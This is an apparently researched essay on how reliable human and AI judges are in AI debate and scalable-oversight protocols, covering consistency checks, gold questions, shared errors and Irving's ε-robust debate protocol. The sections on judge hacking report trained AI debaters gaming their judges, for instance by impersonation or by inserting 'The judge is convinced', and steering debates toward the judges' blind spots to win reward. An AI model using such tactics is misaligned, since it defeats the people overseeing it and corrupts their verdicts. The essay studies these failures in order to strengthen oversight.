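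*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using these checks on AI systems that may be better at a task than anyone who could grade them. The researchers found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast sports records that rose and fell over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. People can spot such contradictions even in tasks they do far worse than the AI, such as chess.

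### Six checks, and questions with known answers

Suppose a debate has narrowed to whether a clinical trial assigned its patients at random.

| Check | Example | A judge who passes it and may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a delay | Judge the same transcript again three weeks later | Remembers the first verdict |
| Paraphrase | "Did chance decide who got the drug?" | Thinks that alternating between patients counts as chance |
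| Negated question | "Was the assignment non-random?" | Misreads the trial's paper the same way both times |
| Swapped sides | Read the challenger's statement first | Prefers the more confident speaker in either order |
| Transitivity | If trial A is better run than B, and B than C, then A must be better run than C | Ranks trials by the length of their reports |
| Probabilities that add up | The chances of random and non-random assignment must total 100% | Always says 50% |

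Asking the same question again tests whether the judge has a fixed answer. Paraphrases, negations and swapped sides test whether wording and order sway the judge. Probabilities can also be checked across a whole argument, because a conclusion that needs every step can't be more likely than its least likely step. A judge who is 60% sure of such a step and 80% sure of the conclusion has at least one of those probabilities wrong.

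Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. A judge who answers by tossing a coin passes a repeated question half the time and a transitivity check three quarters of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of pairwise choices among three options form a cycle. A judge who says yes to everything passes every repeated question but fails every negated one, so a mixture of checks is more informative than many checks of one kind.

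Gold questions are ones whose answers the designers already know, for example because they deliberately misquoted the paragraph under debate. They can expose a judge who is consistently wrong, which none of the six consistency checks can. But designers can write them only where they know the answer, and a judge who does well on them may do worse on questions that nobody can settle. It makes sense to use gold questions in practice debates and consistency checks in real ones.

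### How many repeats are enough?

Designers can hide repeated cases among new ones, so that judges don't treat them differently. The quantity to estimate is the share of cases that get a different verdict the second time, which is a flip rate with the order held fixed. To estimate a flip rate f to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / d²

repeated cases. For a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, that is 385. If 20 judges share them, each gets about 19 repeats. That is enough to measure the group, but each judge's own flip rate will be uncertain by about 13 points either way.

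A flip rate overstates how often a single verdict is off, because either of the two verdicts could be the unusual one. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, use the formula I = 2P(1 − P), where I is the chance of two different decisions and P is the chance that one decision is correct. The same formula applies if e is the chance that a verdict departs from the judge's usual one. Solving it gives

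e = (1 − √(1 − 2f)) / 2,

so a flip rate of 10% means that 5.3% of verdicts are unusual for that judge.

This assumes that all questions are equally noisy. If all the flips instead come from questions where the judge's verdict is a coin toss, those questions make up 20% of the total and the average noise per question is 10%. These are the two extremes, so the true figure lies between 5.3% and 10%. Designers can tell the two situations apart by asking the judge each flipped question twice more. The two new verdicts will differ 10% of the time if the noise is even, and 50% of the time if it is concentrated.

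When judges see an item again too soon, they can repeat their first answer from memory, which makes them look more consistent than they are. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. In most of the papers that gave enough detail to tell, annotators judged the repeated items in the same session. Both papers that compared different delays found more inconsistency after longer ones.

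### How often people fail

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own test, in which people labelled short texts for offensiveness, sentiment and two linguistic properties. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested examiners without telling them that they had seen the prints before. Litvinova and colleagues reanalysed two sets of medical diagnoses.

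| Study | Judges | Delay | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvinova and colleagues | 102 radiologists, mammograms | 3 to 9 months | 21% |
| Litvinova and colleagues | 13 physicians, images of the lower spine | 3 months | 13% |
| Ulery and colleagues | 72 fingerprint examiners | about 7 months | 10% for matching prints, 14% for non-matching |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 online workers, four language tasks | 2 weeks | 26% |

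The language figure is probably too high for ordinary material, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The fingerprints were difficult too, and most examiners who changed their decision moved to "inconclusive" instead of reversing it.

Inconsistency depends more on the question than on the person. Litvinova and colleagues found that consistency varied much more between cases than between experts, and that an expert was more likely to switch on a case that divided other experts. Among the 16 online workers, self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 3 with 200 repeated items per worker. Designers can therefore look for unstable questions by giving each question to two different judges and checking for disagreement, instead of waiting months to repeat it with the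 same judge.

Consistency also depends on what people have to decide. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts tagged errors in Italian descriptions of video clips, then tagged the same descriptions again later. Kappa was 0.66 for intrusive English wording but only 0.19 for missing names. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task weeks or months later. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had written the labelling scheme. AI models scored 0.50 to 0.85 on the labels, but they repeated the task almost immediately.

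People can also give inconsistent ratings when a request is reworded. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Nobody in this dataset rated identical requests twice, so some of the gap may be ordinary noise. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which are a simple kind of gold question.

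Evidence on probabilities is limited. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, three experts answered a questionnaire again after four and a half months. Two of them gave probabilities that implied a negative correlation, which contradicted their other answers.

Asking judges to explain or confirm an earlier verdict tests their consistency less well than asking them to judge again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One praised the accuracy of a response they had just rejected. AI judges can pass a similar test by rereading their own words. When Wu told the model DeepSeek-R1 that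 it had chosen the other response, it accepted this 1.5% of the time when it could see its earlier reasoning, and 51.7% of the time when the record showed only its choice. A repeat judgment is therefore a fair test only if the judge can't see the first verdict.

### What to do with a failed check

When a judge fails a consistency check, designers can discard the case, ask the judge again, send the case to a panel or give the judge less weight. Each option leaves a different mix of cases in the data.

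Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases twice, each time independently. The judge is right 95% of the time on 600 clear cases, 60% on 300 close ones, and 10% on 100 misleading ones. The two verdicts differ in 219 cases.

| Response to different verdicts | Cases kept | Close cases kept | Misleading cases kept | Correct among those kept | Wrong verdicts on misleading cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and use the first verdict | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 76.0% | 90 |
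| Discard the case | 781 | 156 | 82 | 83.3% | 81 |
| Ask the same judge a third time | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 79.3% | 97 |
| Send it to seven new judges of equal ability | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 81.0% | 99 |

Discarding inconsistent cases gives the highest accuracy, but largely because it removes nearly half of the close cases. It removes less than a fifth of the misleading cases, whose share of the remaining mistakes rises from 38% to 62%. A third reading or a panel keeps every case but gets almost all of the misleading ones wrong.

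Down-weighting also keeps every case, but it can penalize judges for being assigned close cases. In this example, a judge who saw only clear cases would flip on 9.5% of them, while an equally able judge who saw only close cases would flip on 48%. Designers should therefore compare judges on the same repeated cases. Even then, consistency may mislead. In *Tongue Image Database Construction Based on the Expert Opinions*, most of the 50 experts who agreed well with themselves also agreed with the others, but some did not, and a consistency score can't show whether those dissenters were mistaken.

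It takes less work to keep whichever of the two conflicting verdicts the judge was more confident in, which Litvinova and colleagues recommend when nothing better is available. Their model predicts that this backfires on cases that most experts get wrong, as does following the more confident of two people.

The fingerprint study offers rare evidence on whether filtering out inconsistent decisions improves accuracy, because Ulery and colleagues knew which prints matched. In the first test, examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs. When retested on a sample of those pairs, they repeated only 30% of the errors. Keeping only repeated decisions would cut the rate of wrong exclusions to roughly 3%, but it would also discard about 15% of the matching pairs.

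The benefit of removing inconsistent raters is less clear when nobody knows the right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. They may have been more careful, but people who rate nearly everything as very harmful also have little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better AI systems.

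*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only clear preferences, 291 of 821 judgements, because people often reversed their slight ones. Its model predicted people's choices with 72.8% accuracy, but that figure covers only comparisons where people had a clear preference.

Asking judges to score the same items again can raise their agreement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On one subset, the correlations between annotators were below 0.25, but when two of them scored it again, their correlation was 0.678. However, the subset was deliberately chosen to include texts with large initial disagreements, so some of the improvement would have occurred anyway. The higher correlation also doesn't show that the new scores were better.

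When the verdicts are training data, designers may not need to drop any comparisons. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep them all and estimate during training how likely each one is to have been flipped. Close cases are worth this effort, because when Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons, the trained model lost almost all of its ability to separate good responses from bad ones. Reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage.

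### Human checking as an interactive proof

A flip shows that one of two answers is wrong, but two matching answers may both be wrong. The two limits per round in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore apply to error itself. In each round, the person asks the AI system for one detail that supports its claim and checks it. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the round with probability at most

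1 − c(1 − q).

In the paper's example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, picks one at random and checks it. If the requirement is that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, the organiser compares their times. If there are J requirements and at least one fails, a correct check finds a failure with probability at least 1/J, so q is 1 − 1/J.

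The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. An evidence score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)) after each passed check. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. Theorem 1 guarantees that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below δ however the AI system adapts its answers. Theorem 2 guarantees that a true claim is accepted with a probability of at least the product, over all rounds, of c times the chance that the AI system answers adequately.

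Suppose each correct check exposes a false claim half the time, δ is 5%, and the AI system always answers adequately. If c is 0.99, five checks are enough, and a true claim passes all of them at least 95% of the time. If c is 0.9, six checks are needed, and the guarantee for a true claim falls to 53%. The guarantee is much worse when checks are weak. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a c of 0.9, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks by the paper's calculation, and a true claim would have almost no guaranteed chance of passing them all.

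The two limits require different kinds of evidence. The limit q can come from the structure of the task, for example when the organiser draws from a complete list. But designers have no such list for a question like whether a study is fatally flawed.

Designers can estimate c with gold questions, which are checks whose correct outcome they already know. If people make no mistakes in 299 such checks, the designers can be 95% confident that c is at least 0.99 for checks of that kind. For the same confidence that c is at least 0.95, 59 checks without a mistake are enough. Hidden repeats can show that c is too low, but not that it is high enough. When the answer to a yes-or-no check flips between two attempts, exactly one of them was wrong, so a flip rate of 10% means that people make mistakes at least 5% of the time.

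Even a long series of gold questions gives only an average, and the theorems need c to hold at every point in every possible exchange. An AI system might give accurate records in a form that is hard to compare. Designers should therefore estimate c separately for each type of check, using an AI system that tries to make the checks difficult, although this covers only the tactics that the system happens to try. The paper tested AI verifiers instead of people, and one model accepted deliberately wrong answers in 6% to 9% of runs.

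### Small changes to the question

UK AISI's research agenda calls for experiments on how small changes affect debate and similar procedures with human judges, and lists this among the questions on which UK AISI knew of no earlier work. Such experiments matter because designers may be unable to prove that an argument is stable. A small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues comes close to addressing half of the problem. About 13% of participants gave inconsistent ratings to equivalent requests with minimal differences in wording. But the survey collected single judgements, without a debate in which a changed answer could affect the conclusion.

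An experiment on debates could reword one disputed subclaim without changing its meaning, such as by replacing "one patient in three" with "a third of patients", and have people judge both versions. Other people would judge the original version twice, to measure how often verdicts change without rewording. If verdicts changed 10% of the time without rewording and 14% with it, detecting the difference would take about 1,000 pairs of verdicts in each group.

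The effect on conclusions would also depend on the argument's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 4, for example, rewording that changes 4% of the answers to subclaims can change up to 16% of conclusions. Random rewording would also understate the danger, since a debater can choose the wording. A tougher experiment would let an AI system search for the harmless-looking change that most affects judges' answers.

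### Consistent mistakes

If the fingerprint examiners' wrong exclusions had been random slips, about 9% of them would have recurred seven months later. In fact 30% did, so some of the prints probably misled the same person in the same way twice. No repeat check would have caught those errors. (The examiners repeated none of their wrong matches, but there were only four.)

Judges can also consistently answer a different question from the one they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". They may pass every retest, so designers would have to discover the difference by interviewing them or comparing how different groups use the word. Shvets similarly warns that an AI model's stable labels are not evidence that it understands the text.

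A judge could pass all six checks without reading the statements. Someone who always rules for the longer statement with complete confidence will give the same verdict after three weeks, under any wording and in either order. Their rankings will never form a cycle, and their probabilities will add up to 100%. A few gold questions on which the shorter statement is correct would expose them.

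## What happens when all judges share the same error?

Suppose 90% of people think that alternating patients between a drug and a placebo counts as random assignment. A panel of seven then reaches the wrong verdict 99.7% of the time, and a second panel agrees with the first 99.5% of the time, so the panels behave almost exactly like a deterministic oracle that gives the wrong answer. Reversing the order of the arguments or asking the same people again next month doesn't help, because the judges misunderstand what "random" means.

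Even if people are right about 99% of questions, debaters may steer a debate toward the other 1%, because they influence which questions come up and developers train them to win. Designers might accept the errors if those questions came up only by chance.

### Why training finds shared errors

Training rewards a debater for every win, whether or not the judge decided correctly. A judge's lapse of attention is little use to a dishonest debater, who can't predict when it will happen. But a debater can exploit an error that most people make against nearly every judge, so it keeps winning and training reinforces the behavior that led to those wins. Researchers call this judge hacking.

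When judges share an error, reducing noise makes that error easier to exploit. An argument that misleads 60% of judges wins a majority vote on a panel of 101 judges 98% of the time.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) demonstrated this problem with AI judges. The researchers trained AI models on mathematics problems with known answers, but an AI judge set the rewards. When a single model argued for its own answers, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned tricks such as impersonation and adding comments like "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent reduced the problem, but the judge's verdicts still became less accurate during training. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, letting the first model reply to its opponent's criticism raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached without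 the reply.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, picking the best of ten candidate responses, with no training, improved accuracy by 20% to 40%, but even this mild selection led to judge hacking in some cases.

People probably wouldn't fall for the same tricks as these AI judges, but they have other weaknesses. UK AISI cites OpenAI experiments with human participants, published in 2020, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. The researchers proposed cross-examination as a remedy for the ambiguity. They found these weaknesses without training an AI system to look for more.

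### Ordinary questions and the ones debaters choose

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, which people normally meet, from the induced distribution, which reaches the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Judges can have very different error rates on the two.

Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and a dishonest debater can end the debate on any one of n questions. If the errors are independent and the debater can predict them, the debater has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of having at least one wrong answer to exploit.

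| Questions the debater can choose from | Chance that the judge gets the chosen one wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A debater who can recognise only half of people's errors still succeeds 39% of the time with 100 questions to choose from.

More generally, if no question is more than w times as common in debates as in ordinary life, the judge's error rate in debates is at most w times the ordinary rate. If the ordinary rate is 1% and w is 10, the error rate in debates is at most 10%. If w is 100, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. In practice w could be very large, because debates can include questions that hardly ever come up in ordinary life, such as how one particular clinic allocated its patients.

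UK AISI has sketched how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe enough to do research inside the company. The argument assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". To make this assumption more plausible, UK AISI restricts the system to AI research questions that don't involve value judgements, because it expects people to have less systematic bias on these questions.

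As another safeguard, the sketch requires the system's final research paper to pass a debate n times in a row. This protects against luck, since a false paper with a one in ten chance of passing each debate by luck would pass five in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. Repetition doesn't help when every judge has the same misconception, because a false paper that passes one debate for that reason passes all five.

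Designers could instead take away some of the debaters' choice. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, AI systems chose which evidence about an image to show a judge that never learned from its mistakes. Accuracy fell as a single adviser became more capable, but stayed level with debate. However, debate barely beat averaging the judge's verdicts over randomly chosen parts of the image, a method that lets nobody influence what the judge sees. Random selection works less well for long arguments. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, whereas a capable challenger might find it immediately.

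### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Irving views debate as a shortcut through a much larger procedure, in which people would answer every question in the argument. For debate to be safe, that full procedure has to be safe, and training has to lead to the same results. Irving notes that systematic human bias can make the full procedure unsafe, whatever the debate rules are.

The full procedure could try to avoid people's errors by asking about the same point in different ways, as voting over several pieces of evidence does. In 2025 Irving proposed a protocol for cases where this fails. The protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones.

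The defender argues that a claim is true and the challenger tries to refute it. The challenger also chooses a rule R that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions for rejection. If a marked question reaches the judge, the challenger can replace the judge's answer with any other. The defender wins only if the argument still holds.

This guards against the worst case, though it seems unfair to the defender. If people really are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, the challenger can mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers. An argument that survives every possible choice of R therefore doesn't depend on people's errors. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win if and only if some argument for the claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. The outcome is less clear for realistic debaters, who could use only rules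 that they can describe efficiently.

The challenger can't write R down, because it would have to cover every possible question. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of the challenger after the debate question appears but before the debate begins. This copy, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question, and the protocol resets it after every answer so that it can't adjust its decisions as the debate goes on. The designers test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. This takes no human judgement, so the sample can be large. About 38,000 questions are enough to measure a rejection rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points. It is harder for Cliff to predict the debate well enough to identify in advance which questions are worth rejecting.

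The protocol must also specify which distribution of questions ε is measured on. Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, but about 63% of the questions that skilled debaters bring to them. If the challenger may reject only 1% of the questions that arise in debates, most of the judges' errors go uncorrected. If the limit applies to ordinary questions instead, the challenger can correct every error but can also badly damage honest arguments. Designers can observe the distribution of debate questions by watching trained debaters, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

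### How large is ε, and which arguments survive?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI alignment, raised two objections to the proposal. The first was that experiments can't establish ε if nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions people will judge.

Irving replied that designers can, in some cases, pay for more accurate answers, for example from teams with more expertise and time, and compare them with the ordinary judges' answers. If designers also know the distribution of questions, the comparison gives them some idea of ε. Alternatively, he suggested, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing".

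The first method is more useful, but it misses any error that the expert teams also make. The second measures how much error the designers can protect against, which may be much less than they need to. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the system stops working at an ε of 2%, the designers will choose a value below 2% and the guarantee will not hold.

Wei Dai's second objection was that the challenger might be able to reject every useful argument. He imagined replacing the human judge with a device that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, but ε is a share of all programs. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny part of the total, so the challenger can reject all of them. The defender is then left with whatever they could have proved without the device. The objection assumes that the challenger sees the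 debate question before choosing what to reject, as in the version with Cliff.

The same thing could happen with human judges. The questions about one clinical trial make up far less than 1% of the questions people ordinarily answer, so a challenger could overrule the judge on all of them.

Arguments do better if the limit applies to the questions within each argument. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers are sound, each paper counts equally, and 66 are in its favour. With an ε of 5%, the challenger can overturn the verdicts on four papers, which leaves 62, still a majority. A claim with only 50 papers in its favour would fail, as would a chain of 1,000 steps. But this version needs the much stronger assumption that people are wrong on at most 5% of the questions in every argument, including arguments that a dishonest defender has filled with questions people get wrong.

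If the limit on the challenger is loose, the challenger can defeat honest arguments, but a tight limit assumes away much of the original problem. With Irving's proposal, we can state exactly what designers would need to know about human error, but nobody has yet found a limit that is both realistic and useful. The second reply to Wei Dai at least suggests a test. If the system stops making progress at any ε above zero, arguments of the required kind are too rare to rely on.

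### Errors that come from attacks

Paul Christiano, who developed amplification, distinguishes random failures from failures that an input causes. Reliability amplification combines several copies of a system so that occasional random failures don't matter. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade the others too. Christiano calls such an input an attack. Security amplification is his term for the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy.

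The proposed method breaks every question into simpler ones, assuming that an attack has to be fairly complicated. Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a person generating questions at random produces Q. "When did this happen?" is simpler than "Did this cause the Great Depression?" because it comes up in answering many different questions. If nobody in the group sees a question complicated enough to contain an attack, the group is safe from attacks that would work on any single member.

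Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful and well-briefed person, but he would not feel safe assuming this of 10³⁰. One person who reads a question every 30 seconds can test about 200,000 a year, so a dedicated team could partly check the assumption for 10⁸ questions. The drawback of splitting up the work is lost skill. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates badly, and after enough splitting the group may know only that it should look words up in a dictionary.

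This might protect people from long, manipulative arguments, but it doesn't help with misconceptions. "Is alternating between patients random?" is a simple question, and 90% of people in the example get it wrong. Even without any attacks, a 1% error rate would mean a million wrong answers among 10⁸ questions.

### Correct answers that combine badly

Judges can also share an error about how pieces of evidence depend on each other. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. All ten rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail, and anyone who treated them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

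Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the research, and each paper has an 80% chance of being reassuring if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of danger to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case a dangerous system produces reassuring papers as often as a safe one does. The same ten results then leave a 17% chance of danger, so a judge who assesses every paper correctly could still be wrong about the system.

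Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlation between papers: AI researchers with the same training, human reviewers with the same biases, and methods that many papers share. They add that papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two are correlated. So a low error correlation between each pair of judges doesn't guarantee that the whole panel is independent.

They also expect training to make the remaining errors harder to find, because AI systems that learn from human approval will mostly make the mistakes that people overlook. In many fields, later experiments would expose such mistakes, but an overly favourable safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the problem.

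An AI system could reduce this difficulty by selecting a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to consider, but people would then have to trust the selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest replacing a large body of research with a few new studies that capture most of what it found. They would score these studies by how well another AI system can use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then check less material more carefully, though they would still have to judge how the new studies depend on one another.

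### Judges who make different mistakes

Controlling argument order does not correct shared errors. Once somebody has noticed such an error, a rubric can remove it, for example by stating that alternating assignment is not random assignment. Gold questions can then test whether the judges have understood. Neither helps with errors nobody has found yet. The most promising remedies for those are panels whose members make different mistakes and judges who can decline to decide.

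In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a larger jury won't help if its members share the same biases, because the majority will still make the same error. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that how a jury copes with the worst claims a debater could steer it towards matters more than how it copes with an average claim. They leave open how well calibrated the jurors' confidence needs to be, what kind of diversity matters, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether juries should combine people and AI systems.

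Diversity helps a majority vote only if enough of the judges are free of the error. Suppose statisticians are right about the alternating trial 90% of the time and lay people 10% of the time.

| Panel of seven | Majority is right | At least two judges give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No statisticians | 0.3% | 15% |
| Two statisticians | 7% | 88% |
| Three statisticians | 26% | 98% |
| Four statisticians | 74% | 99.7% |

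Two statisticians on a panel of seven nearly always split the vote, even though they almost never win it. Designers could therefore send a case to an expert whenever at least two judges disagree with the rest. If every judge is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions, this rule would refer about 15% of those cases unnecessarily.

Research on AI judges provides some evidence for letting a minority of judges reject an answer. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that a majority vote among 14 AI judges reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting an answer whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. The minority rule did better partly because nearly 10% of the judges' outputs were missing or malformed, which affected majority votes more. A statistical correction based on five human-graded sets of answers reduced the error further, to 1.2%.

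Different judges can still make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. A better mix might exist, but finding it would require knowing which judge is wrong on which question.

The evidence that diversity helps discussion also comes from AI judges. When Carro and colleagues ran panels of seven identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. But Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels, and their debaters argued for assigned statements instead of searching for the claims most likely to mislead the judges. Nobody has shown that a diverse panel of people resists debaters who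 have trained against it.

### Judges who decline to decide

Human judges of debates have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. But a quarter of the most confident verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiment were wrong, even though the debaters had not trained to make judges confident. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) extends Condorcet's jury theorem to judges who take their own confidence into account, but tests the result only in simulations.

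Judges can abstain only if they feel doubt, and people who share a misconception may feel none. Someone who is sure that alternation is random has no reason to pass the case on. Irving's protocol avoids this weakness by giving the power to reject to the challenger, who may know about the judges' errors even when the judges don't.

Agreement among judges may itself be a reason for caution. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts in which someone may have captured the judges. It defends a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, that acquitted a defendant if the judges voted unanimously to convict. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and seven judges are each right 80% of the time. Suppose also that for 10% of false claims, the debater has an argument that convinces every judge.

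A claim that wins by 6 votes to 1 is then true 99.9% of the time, but one that wins by 7 to 0 is true only 68% of the time. Even a 4 to 3 verdict is more reliable than a unanimous one, at 82%. The difference shrinks if the misleading argument convinces each judge only 90% of the time. A unanimous verdict is then right 81% of the time, and a 6 to 1 verdict 91%. A debater who knew the rule could also try to leave one judge unconvinced.

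Rejecting every unanimous verdict would discard too many correct ones, because these judges vote unanimously for 21% of true claims. Designers could instead send a sample of unanimous verdicts to people with different training, who would check the original evidence without reading the debate. If these people often disagree with the panel, the designers have found a shared error and can write it into the rubric. If they agree, either the verdicts are right or the second group shares the error.
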